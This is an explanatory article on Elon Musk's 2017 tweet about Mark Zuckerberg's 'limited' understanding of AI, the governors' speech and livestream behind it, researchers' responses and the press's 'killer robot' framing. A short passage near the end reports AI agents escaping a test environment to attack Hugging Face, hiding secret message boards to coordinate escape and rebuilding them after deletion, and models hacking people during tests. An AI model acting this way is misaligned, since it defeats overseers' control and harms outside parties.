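# Elon Musk's 2017 tweet about Mark Zuckerberg's "limited" understanding of AI, and how the press covered it

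## What Musk and Zuckerberg said in July 2017

On 25 July 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, had a limited understanding of artificial intelligence (AI). Two days earlier a viewer had asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears of AI, and Zuckerberg had replied that it was "pretty irresponsible" to put forward doomsday scenarios. Musk had recently urged the governors of the US states to regulate AI early, and he and Zuckerberg had argued about its dangers in private as far back as 2014.

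### The two men and the terms they used

Both men ran companies that depended on AI. Facebook had two billion users and a team of researchers building voice and face recognition, while Tesla used AI for its cars' self-driving features, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017). Facebook's AI lab was led by Yann LeCun, who had helped develop the neural network, one of the field's main tools.

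Musk also funded people who worried about AI. He was co-chairman of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company less than two years old, as The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* noted that July. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a long New York Times article on the dispute, reports that he had helped create OpenAI to build very capable AI with safeguards, and that he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks.

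An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation. Musk had called AI an existential threat since 2014, when he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was "probably" the biggest one. He was worried about machines more capable than any that existed. Every AI product that Facebook or Tesla had on the market in 2017 was narrow AI, meaning a system built for a particular task, such as recognising a face or steering a car. General AI would be able to do most of what a person can, and a superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended on Twitter that August, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

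### The dinner of 19 November 2014

Zuckerberg thought this was alarmist. On 19 November 2014, he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California, with two senior researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other Facebook executives. The Facebook group tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, but failed. LeCun, one of the guests, recalled to Metz that Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

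That sentence is nearly all that is public about the conversation. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the dinner in detail, and the one named witness worked for Zuckerberg. Metz's June 2018 article was the first report of the dinner, so the journalists who covered the 2017 exchange did not know about it. Despite the disagreement, Musk telephoned Facebook's LeCun a few weeks after the dinner to ask for the names of top AI researchers who might work on Tesla's self-driving project.

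### Musk before the governors, 15 July 2017

Musk spoke on Saturday 15 July 2017 at the closing session of the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. The association had advertised his appearance as a talk about innovation in *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear*. AI took up a small part of the hour, which also covered driverless cars and space travel, according to Morris (2017) in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. The subject came up because Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs.

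Musk's answer, as transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, was mostly about timing. He said that governments normally set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests and many years pass, and that the companies concerned resist it. Society could live with that delay for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs or bad food, he argued, because these harmed some people but not society as a whole. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", which meant that waiting until after a disaster to regulate it might be too late.

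He then said that companies would not slow down on their own, because a firm that didn't build AI would be crushed by competitors that did, and shareholders would ask any firm that hesitated why it wasn't moving faster. In his view, only a regulator could stop "all the teams in the game" at once, make sure that the work was safe and then let them continue. Musk said that he opposed over-regulation and found it irksome to be regulated. But he pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency for air safety, and doubted that the average person would want to abolish it and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

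The best-known line of Musk's speech is that people will not know how to react "until people see, like, robots going down the street killing people". He offered this as the kind of sight it would take to alarm the public, but he spent longer describing the danger from AI without a physical body. He said an AI in the network could start a war with fake news stories, forged emails and bogus press releases. In the example that Morris reports, a system told to raise the value of defence investments does so by provoking a war through hacking and disinformation. Musk was also worried about jobs. In the transcript, he used the phrase "the scariest problem" straight after predicting that robots will do everything better than people, and he admitted that he did not know what to do about it. The public-radio report that KQED ran as *Elon Musk Warns Governors* applied the same phrase to AI in general.

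The governors were divided over Musk's warning. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, said he had spent more time thinking about it than about anything else he heard that weekend, according to Spokane Public Radio (2017). Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had been trying to reduce regulation in his state, was surprised at the idea of bringing in rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He also asked what Musk wanted "beyond slow down", as quoted in a critical commentary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Musk replied that government should first "gain insight" by setting up an agency to make sure it understood the situation.

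That reply partly meets Ducey's objection, since an agency that only studies the field does not need to know in advance what it will find. But Musk was now requesting much less than he had earlier in the same session, when he asked for the power to halt every company, and he did not say how the study would lead to that power. He said that he had exposure to the most cutting-edge AI and that people should be really concerned about it, but he described no system and gave no probability, so the governors had to take his word. AI researchers were unimpressed, and one of them, Pedro Domingos, tweeted only "Sigh" in response.

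### Zuckerberg's Facebook Live, 23 July 2017

On the afternoon of Sunday 23 July, eight days after the speech, Zuckerberg broadcast live on Facebook from his backyard for nearly ninety minutes while he smoked meat. About fifty minutes in, he came to a viewer's question about AI. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg says Elon Musk’s AI ‘doomsday’ predictions* (Shankar, 2017) identifies the viewer as Scott Townend. Townend said he had watched a recent interview with Musk, whose "largest fear for future was AI", and asked, "What are your thoughts on AI and how it could affect the world?"

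Zuckerberg read the question aloud, according to Clifford in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*. Every version of the question names Musk, but a Fox News report gives the written one a different ending, about how AI could affect "networks in a 'deep' way". If Townend typed that, Zuckerberg simplified the question as he read it, and Townend was probably thinking of the governors' meeting, where Musk had warned of "deep intelligence in the network", according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*.

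IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* prints Zuckerberg's answer at length. He said that he had "pretty strong opinions on this" and was optimistic, especially about AI. He did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he found really negative and "in some ways" pretty irresponsible. He argued that AI was already helping to diagnose disease and match patients with drugs, and that it would give many people better care than they could otherwise get. Car accidents were still one of the top causes of death, he said, and eliminating them with AI would be "a dramatic improvement". He expected many such gains within five to ten years.

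He made one concession. Technology can always serve good and bad ends, he said, so "you need to be careful about how you build it" and about what you build and how people will use it. Then he turned to those who wanted to slow the building of AI down, a position that he called "really questionable":

- Whoever argues against AI is arguing against safer cars that will not have accidents.
- The same person is arguing against better diagnosis for people who are sick.
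- He did not see how "in good conscience some people can do that".

Torres (2017), in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg trade insults over future robot invasion*, noted that Zuckerberg hadn't named Musk but thought it was clear whom he meant. The remark about slowing down supports her reading, because Musk had told the governors that companies should "slow down" and wait until regulators were satisfied. The two men did disagree on this point. If AI saves lives through safer cars and better diagnosis, delaying it would mean more deaths, and Musk had not said how he would weigh those deaths against the risk from AI.

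Zuckerberg's argument is weaker when it moves from slowing AI down to "arguing against AI". Musk was selling cars with self-driving features, and he had asked for checks before companies went further, much as regulators already check cars and aircraft. Zuckerberg's charge fits someone who wants no AI at all. Reuters narrowed the gap between the two positions by reporting that Zuckerberg could not see how people might want to slow AI down "through regulation", but he does not mention regulation in the answer as IBTimes UK printed it.

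### The thread of 25 July

Musk did not reply to Zuckerberg directly. He was answering a Twitter user, Darren Cunningham, as Brown, in *Elon Musk Slams Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘Limited’ Understanding of A.I*, also reported. Cunningham had posted a link to a story in the Silicon Valley Business Journal under the words "Zuckerberg blasts @elonmusk warnings against artificial intelligence as 'pretty irresponsible'". The tag brought the post to Musk's notice, and the wording turned a remark about unnamed naysayers into an attack on him. Musk answered:

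> I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited.

Musk's 13-word reply went out to 10.6 million followers. He cited a conversation with Zuckerberg as his grounds for judging, then called Zuckerberg's understanding limited. SiliconANGLE (2017) pointed out the same day that Musk did not say how it was limited or what the two had said in the conversation.

The times of the two posts can be worked out from their ID numbers. Twitter gives every tweet a "Snowflake ID", a 64-bit number that contains the time of posting, as documented in Epoch Converter's *Snowflake ID timestamps on Discord, X/Twitter, Instagram, Mastodon and others*. The last 22 binary digits identify the machine that issued the number and its place in a sequence. Dividing the ID by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) and dropping the fraction removes those digits and leaves the number of milliseconds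 since Twitter's own starting point, 01:42:54.657 GMT on 4 November 2010. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts this to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer time. For Musk's reply, the total is 1,500,966,423,018 milliseconds.

| Tweet | Number | Milliseconds from Twitter's starting point | Time on 25 July 2017 (GMT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham's post | 889743281516564480 | 212,131,328,944 | 07:05:03 |
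| Musk's reply | 889743782387761152 | 212,131,448,361 | 07:07:03 |

Musk therefore replied at 12:07 a.m. in California, which was 3:07 a.m. in New York. A Reuters report, published by SBS as *Geek fight! Musk says Zuckerberg naive about killer robots*, gave the time as "3:07 a.m. California time (1007 GMT)", three hours too late. Metz's article reproduces the tweet with the stamp 3:07 AM and no time zone. It also reproduces Musk's August 2014 tweet about Bostrom's book, stamped 10:33 PM, and that tweet's ID number gives a posting time of 10:33 p.m. in New York. Both stamps are thus in New York time, and the most likely explanation for the error is that someone at Reuters read a similar stamp as California time and converted it to GMT.

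Musk replied 119 seconds after Cunningham posted, which is long enough to read a tweet and skim a news story but too short to find and watch the passage in a ninety-minute video. He may have already seen the broadcast on Sunday or read about it on Monday, but if not, he was reacting to the word "blasts".

Elsewhere in the thread, Musk linked with approval to an essay by the blogger Tim Urban on the threat from superintelligent AI, according to a Verge article that survives as TechYes' *Elon Musk dismisses Mark Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI threat as ‘limited’*. Urban's essay discusses many of the same ideas as Bostrom's book, including the idea that exponential growth in computing power could carry existing AI to superintelligence. Musk later tweeted about that growth too. Readers could therefore see that he had superintelligence in mind and where to look for his reasons, but he did not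 explain in either tweet what Zuckerberg had failed to understand.

One reader, a mechanical engineer who counted himself among the sceptics, suggested that Musk set out "some very strong arguments in a well written blog piece" (quoted in Samuelson's *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). Musk replied, "Movie on the subject coming soon…" The Next Web complained in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI is ‘limited’* (2017) that he gave neither a title nor a date. Some of his followers guessed that he meant the science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049*, according to IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight*.

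He more probably meant *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 78-minute documentary about AI by Chris Paine, which premiered in April 2018. GeekWire reported that Musk is one of its prominent interviewees, and *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) described how he promoted it on Twitter that week. The subject and his part in it fit, but "soon" turned out to be more than eight months, and the identification remains an inference.

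Nobody has established which conversation with Zuckerberg Musk was referring to. SlashGear's *Billionaire AI Battle* (2017), published the day of the tweet, left open whether the two had spoken since the broadcast or at some earlier meeting. A talk after the broadcast would have had to take place between Sunday afternoon and midnight on Monday. The dinner of November 2014 is their only conversation about AI with a known date, and Metz describes both the dinner and the tweet without saying that the tweet refers to the dinner. If Musk meant the dinner, he was judging Zuckerberg by a conversation more than two and a half years earlier, when Facebook's AI lab was still new. Zuckerberg did not mention Musk's tweet when he wrote about AI on Facebook later on 25 July, as Fortune (2017) observed.

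## What "limited understanding" could mean, and who was accused of it

Musk never explained what Zuckerberg had failed to understand. He may have meant machine learning, the technique behind most AI products of 2017, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He may also have meant that Zuckerberg had not grasped the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous, or had misjudged how early governments had to regulate AI. Several AI researchers thought Musk was the one who did not understand AI.

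### What Musk probably meant

There is little evidence that Musk meant machine learning. Late in 2016 Zuckerberg unveiled Jarvis, an assistant he had built to run the lights, music and security in his home. Brown recalled on the day of the tweet that Musk had dismissed it as "really not A.I." But Jarvis was a hobby project, so Musk's low opinion of it is weak evidence of what he thought about Zuckerberg's knowledge of the field.

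The thread suggests that Musk meant a limited understanding of superintelligence, the subject of a Tim Urban essay he recommended there and called "excellent". In February 2017, he had told an audience in Dubai that an AI "much smarter than the smartest human on Earth" would be dangerous. At a conference in Washington in July, he argued that people's forecasts would always be too conservative because hardware and software were both improving exponentially.

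Musk was more explicit seven months after the tweet, when he accused the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker of a similar lack of understanding. Pinker had said on a podcast that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the AI threat. According to NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*, he also compared the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, a date fault that many people expected to cripple computers in 2000. Musk tweeted that humanity was in deep trouble if "even Pinker" did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI.

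Musk wrote in that tweet, reproduced in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments* (Morris, 2018), that general AI differs in having a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function is the score that a system tries to make as high as possible. A car's score covers only driving, but a system with an open-ended utility function might do almost anything to raise its score. The figure of a million cannot have been a measurement, because no general AI existed. Still, the distinction is a valid reply to Pinker because, as Morris argued, the good behaviour of a self-driving car is not very relevant to what a far more general machine might decide to do.

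In July 2017, Zuckerberg had responded much as Pinker did, answering a warning about superintelligence by talking about safer cars. But he knew that narrow and general AI were different. In 2016 he told financial analysts that computers would surpass people at seeing, hearing and understanding language within ten years, but that this did not mean they would "be thinking or be generally better", according to CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years*. If the tweet was about superintelligence, Musk could fairly say at most that Zuckerberg thought it too remote to worry about, but he presented that disagreement about the future as ignorance.

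Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed most openly about regulation. Musk had told the governors that they should be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive", as quoted in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. The Cipher Brief quoted Zuckerberg as saying that nobody had rushed to make rules for aeroplanes "before we figured out how they would fly". But Cunningham's post did not mention regulation, so the thread gives little reason to think that Musk had it in mind.

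After the tweet, LeCun wrote that calling for regulation because a superintelligence might soon take over the world was "either crazy or hugely premature", in a comment printed by City AM's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* (2017). He used the same comparison, likening it to founding the Federal Aviation Administration in 1870, three decades before controlled flight, when people knew that flight was possible in principle but not how to achieve it. Nobody could have written useful rules for aircraft in 1870. But people could learn from plane crashes, and Musk's argument to the governors was that society could not learn about superintelligence that way. The right time to regulate therefore depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much warning people would get.

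### Zuckerberg's post that evening

On the evening of 25 July, Zuckerberg (2017) congratulated his company's researchers on a prize in *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award*. Vanian (2017) interpreted the reference to the prize as Zuckerberg's way of showing Musk that he had more than a "limited" understanding of AI, in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*.

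The prize was one of two best-paper awards given that year by CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, according to CVPR's *Opening Ceremony* (2017). The Facebook paper was "Densely Connected Convolutional Networks", by Gao Huang, Zhuang Liu, Laurens van der Maaten and Kilian Weinberger. Van der Maaten worked at Facebook's AI lab. The other winning paper came from Apple. A convolutional network recognises images by passing them through a series of layers, each of which normally receives only the output of the layer before it. In the winning design, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block, so the network can reuse simple features, such as edges, without relearning them.

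This was important work in narrow AI. It is a fair reply to anyone who thought Facebook lacked expertise in machine learning, although it is better evidence of what Zuckerberg's employees knew than of what he knew. It has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous or when governments should act.

Zuckerberg also explained his optimism in the post. He wrote that basic research helps systems ranging from medical diagnosis and self-driving cars to Facebook's News Feed, and that "every time we improve our AI methods, all of these systems get better." If so, the same research might also bring general AI closer, which is what Musk was afraid of.

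Musk and Zuckerberg were "talking past each other about different forms of AI", according to AIwire's *Regulate AI?*, published that week. Zuckerberg's examples, such as safer cars and medical diagnosis, were narrow AI, meaning systems that carry out defined tasks. Musk was mostly worried about a general AI that might never exist, so safer cars would not have reassured him. But AIwire also pointed out that Musk had linked his call for regulation to job losses, which narrow AI can cause. Clearer terms would not have settled whether to slow AI development. If narrow and general AI depend on the same basic research, a regulator who halted work on general AI would probably delay safer cars and better diagnosis too.

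### The researchers who said the same of Musk

Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, criticised Musk on 17 July, eight days before the tweet. He told an audience at MIT that people who called AI an existential threat, such as Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Brooks said those who did work in the field knew how hard it was to make anything good enough to sell.

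Brooks also suggested why outsiders made this mistake, in a TechCrunch interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). When we see a person perform a task very well, we can judge their general competence, but we wrongly apply the same rule to machines. When AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind lab, beat champions at the board game Go, people concluded that it was so smart it could do "just about anything", but it could only play Go. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued similarly in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that a ten-year-old is smarter than AlphaGo.

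The interviewer objected that Musk was talking about how smart AI was going to be. Brooks replied that a regulation either changes something now, in which case Musk should say which behaviour he wants to change, or changes nothing and is pointless. He would rather discuss rules for self-driving Teslas, "because that's a real issue". This was a good challenge to Musk, who had named no specific rule, but it did not answer the interviewer's objection. Brooks's theory explains why AlphaGo's success is poor evidence of general intelligence, but it leaves open whether later systems will have it.

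Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, told the same MIT audience that he was more worried about people frightening the public without good reason. He thought dystopian predictions did not match what was happening in the field. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics added that people "will always be in charge of our technology". Pratt was describing the research of the time, which he knew well, but Brady gave no argument for his prediction. All three speakers worked for companies that built robots or cars and might have had to obey the rules Musk wanted.

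Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, told Wired in exasperation that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI", but none of it had "made a dent", a remark Vanian quoted. In an interview with Kwang (2018), Domingos said people worry that computers will become too smart and take over, when the real trouble is that they are "too stupid" and have taken over already. On this view, harm comes from giving important decisions to systems that make foolish mistakes, and people who wait for smarter machines will miss it.

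Etzioni's statement to Discover was the most hostile to regulation. He said that Musk's "obsession" with an existential threat distracted the public from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He argued that AI was a tool that could save many lives in transport and medicine, and that it "needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He proposed better public education instead, along with research on "AI guardians", which would monitor other AI systems to make sure they obeyed human laws and values. That proposal concedes some ground to Musk, because it assumes that AI systems might not do what their owners want.

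Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist in the same article but agreed with him that governments should start regulating AI immediately. He wanted rules for "the stupid AI we have today", including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away, and he expected safety researchers to work out the necessary safeguards by then.

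Galanos (2019) made an academic version of the complaint about outsiders in *Exploring expanding expertise*, which traces how public warnings about AI between 2014 and 2018 influenced policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the prestigious people who gave these warnings "expanding experts", meaning that they had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The description fits Musk, but Zuckerberg was not an AI researcher either, so doubts about Musk's credentials are no reason to trust Zuckerberg's optimism.

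### Whether researchers were better judges

Knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting what later ones will do. The best example is Go, which top researchers had expected machines to need another decade to master. Two weeks before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo in January 2016, LeCun said a strong Go program was unlikely to exist, according to Metz. He was a leading expert on the kind of network AlphaGo used, and he was wrong about a program that had already been built. His error doesn't make Musk right, but it weakens the case for deferring to researchers about what AI will be able to do.

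Researchers also disagreed. In March 2018 Etzioni told a conference that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. But Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Metz that he and his colleagues were creating very powerful systems and that "we cannot understand their impact". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thought both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. He did not believe the threat had arrived, but he wanted to prepare for it while things were calm.

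A survey published two months before the tweet gives a better idea of how common such worries were. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (about 21%) replied in May and June 2016. Their combined forecasts put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, at 50% within 45 years and 10% within nine.

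If it did arrive, the median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and of an extremely good one at 20%. The researchers also read part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous:

| Question about Russell's argument | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | 70% said at least moderately important; 30% said no |
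| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | 63% said less valuable; 28% equally valuable; about 8% more valuable |

Both camps could find support in the survey. Seventy percent of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important, so it was not a fringe concern, and a 5% chance of something like extinction is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's remark that he did not understand the "naysayers". But most respondents agreed with LeCun and Etzioni that other work was more valuable at the time.

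The survey is also a reason to distrust such forecasts. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues instead asked some respondents about every occupation, which is logically similar, the estimate was 122 years. The wording would not make a 77-year difference if people had a settled view of the future. Differences between those who replied and those who did not may also have biased the results. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who did not reply, although seniority did not predict when people expected such machines.

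### What has happened since

In July 2017 Zuckerberg expected large improvements from AI within five to ten years, which means by July 2027 at the latest. He was partly right about driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers without a driver in several US cities, and its researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. But Zuckerberg had talked about eliminating car accidents, and there are still too few driverless cars to change the number of deaths on US roads, which was about 37,000 in 2017 and about 39,000 in 2024.

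His medical forecast, which promised better care for patients, is harder to judge. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Biohub, the research organisation he founded with his wife, had released models of cells and proteins that were helping scientists to design drugs. Those tools are a real gain for researchers, but he still described cures as something to come.

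AI has advanced much faster than most researchers expected. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast was that it would take 43 years to build a machine that could routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* noted in August 2026 that an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The comparison is not exact, because the survey's milestone required the machine to do such work routinely and to choose its own theorems, but Musk's claim that forecasts would be too conservative has held up well.

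Some of what he feared has happened on a small scale. Platformer described how an OpenAI agent meant to stay in an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape, and rebuilt them after the company deleted the first ones. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked people and organisations during routine security tests. These incidents resemble the AI "in the network" that Musk described to the governors more than his robots in the street, and they count against Brady's assurance that people will always be in charge. They are not evidence that AI will cause human extinction, since the companies discovered the incidents and tightened their controls.

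Brooks still doubts Musk's predictions. In February 2026 he called Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). But that criticism is about robot bodies, which a superintelligence would not need.

Zuckerberg has changed more than Brooks. In July 2025 he announced that Meta, formerly Facebook, would build superintelligence for everyone. In the accompanying letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he predicted a "new era of personal empowerment". He also acknowledged that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", as Fortune (2025) noted.

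His 2026 manifesto has a section on existential risk. He writes there that AI might gain enough control to put "humanity in peril", and he proposes to prevent this through a balance of power:

- People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
- If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everybody had one, justice would improve.
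- Companies should therefore distribute superintelligence widely, so that people and their AI agents keep one another in check.

Zuckerberg acknowledges a serious difficulty with this plan. An AI that improved itself might become more powerful than everyone else combined, and a company that refused to let its AI improve itself would fall behind. He answers that Meta and other companies must build enough computing capacity to stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals. That requires competing companies to restrain themselves, and Musk had told the governors in 2017 that competition would make such restraint impossible.

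Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accused Zuckerberg of misunderstanding powerful AI, much as Musk had nine years earlier. The column's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, when the recent escapes raise the question of whether anyone can control it. He also does not explain how his plan would cope with a disaster that allows no second attempt, such as an engineered pandemic. He does propose limits on dangerous materials to address biological weapons, but he would wait for "harmful examples" before changing strategy further, which is the reactive approach Musk had warned against. However, Zuckerberg now sets out part of the argument about superintelligence himself, so it is no longer plausible that he has never grasped it.

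Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. It makes the chatbot Grok and has since become part of SpaceX. Founding it was consistent with what he had told the governors about competition, but it makes Pinker's accusation of hypocrisy harder to answer. In 2018 Musk could reply that his cars were only narrow AI, but that reply doesn't cover xAI, which he founded to build general AI.

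## How news outlets made it a feud over killer robots

Most outlets that covered Musk's tweet reported it as a fight between two billionaires, and several said the fight was about killer robots. Outlets frame a story by choosing what it is about, and that choice makes some facts prominent and leaves others out. A reporter who thinks this story is a quarrel will lead with the insult, while one who thinks it is about regulation will lead with the governors' meeting. Four frames recur in the coverage: a personal fight, science fiction come true, a distraction from present harms, and two executives protecting their brands.

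### From the tweet to the headlines

Many outlets took their story from Reuters, a news agency that sells the same text to customers around the world. Reuters described a "tech wizard war of words" over whether robots would become smart enough to kill the people who made them. Neither Musk's tweet nor the Zuckerberg remarks that Reuters quoted mentioned robots.

SBS, an Australian broadcaster, ran the Reuters story under the headline "Geek fight! Musk says Zuckerberg naive about killer robots". The South African site IOL, which filed the story under motoring, used the same headline, so the wording probably came from Reuters. In the United States, the Las Vegas Review-Journal ran the same text under the headline "Musk calls Zuckerberg's knowledge of robots 'limited'". That headline is milder but no more accurate, because Musk was replying to a post about artificial intelligence.

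The French agency AFP called the exchange a duel in *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). BusinessWorld, a newspaper in the Philippines, ran the same text under a milder headline, *Tech billionaires Musk, Zuckerberg trade barbs over artificial intelligence*. AFP also wrote that Musk gave his opinion "when asked about Zuckerberg's comment" on Twitter, but nobody had asked him. Musk chose to answer Cunningham's post, which was a statement with a link and a tag.

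Musk had not said what "the subject" was, so anyone who paraphrased him had to decide. AFP wrote that he thought Zuckerberg had limited "knowledge of artificial intelligence", and the Guardian's report, *Killer robots?* (Solon, 2017), used the phrase "knowledge of the field". Both versions suggest that Zuckerberg was ignorant of the technology. The Verge and the Washington Post wrote instead that Musk meant the threat from AI. The Independent also ran the Post's story, as *Elon Musk says Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI threat is 'limited'* (Holley, 2017). The Verge and the Post's reading fits the rest of the thread better, but none of the four reports told readers that it was interpreting Musk's words.

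Some reports also made simpler mistakes. Solon put Musk's reply one day after the broadcast instead of two, and the Los Angeles Times put the governors' meeting in June instead of July. A garbled sentence by Samuelson in Fortune attributed to Zuckerberg the very warnings against AI that he had called "pretty irresponsible." IBTimes UK's report was one of the most flippant, but it was more careful on an important point, telling readers that "blast" was Cunningham's description of what Zuckerberg had done.

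### Ten reports compared

The table below covers the Reuters and AFP stories, seven other reports or essays from 2017, and the long New York Times article of June 2018. Nextgov's *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017) reprints an Atlantic essay by Ian Bogost, who writes about technology and media. These ten prominent English-language pieces were chosen by hand rather than at random, so the counts can't be generalized to the coverage as a whole.

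In the regulation column, "both sides" means the text includes Musk's call for regulation and Zuckerberg's objection to slowing AI down. The last column is about the Tim Urban essay on superintelligence that Musk recommended in the thread.

| Report | Headline has a word for a fight or quarrel | Headline mentions robots | Regulation dispute | Quotes an AI researcher | Mentions Urban's essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
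| Reuters, in SBS | Yes ("fight") | Yes | Both sides | No | No |
| AFP, *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* | Yes ("duel") | No | Musk's side | No | No |
| Guardian, Solon | Yes ("row") | Yes | Musk's side | No | No |
| The Verge, in TechYes | No | No | Both sides | Yes | Yes |
| Fortune, Samuelson | No ("dissed") | No | Musk's side | No | No |
| Los Angeles Times | Yes ("clash") | No | Musk's side | No | No |
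| Washington Post, Holley | No | No | Both sides | No | No |
| IBTimes UK | Yes ("bun fight", "spat") | No ("killer AI") | No | No | No |
| The Atlantic, in Nextgov | Yes ("fighting") | Yes | Musk's side | No | No |
| New York Times, Metz | Yes ("feud") | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Seven of the ten headlines contain a word for a fight or quarrel, and four mention robots, but the headlines are a poor guide to the articles. Reuters had the silliest headline of the ten, but reported that the two men "sharply disagree" about tougher regulation. Holley went further and quoted Musk's reason for treating AI differently from car accidents and faulty drugs. Anyone who read either story to the end would have learned what the practical disagreement was.

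The gap is larger in the last two columns. Eight of the ten outlets quoted no AI researcher, although several researchers had publicly criticised Musk the week before. Only The Verge mentioned Urban's essay, the closest Musk came to offering an argument that day.

### Where the killer robots came from

The image of killer robots came from Musk himself, and five of the ten reports quote his line to the governors about robots going down the street killing people. He had used it as an example of what it would take to alarm the public, but AFP presented it as a forecast, writing that he had warned smart machines "could start wars or kill people in streets". AFP was the only one of the ten to report his warning about machines starting wars, which he had described at greater length, but it did not explain how a machine would do that.

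The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was already using "killer robots" to mean autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on such weapons in an open letter. The campaign's *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles about the letter and notes that much of the attention went to famous signatories, including Musk. Some readers in 2017 had therefore already seen his name next to "killer robots" in stories about autonomous weapons.

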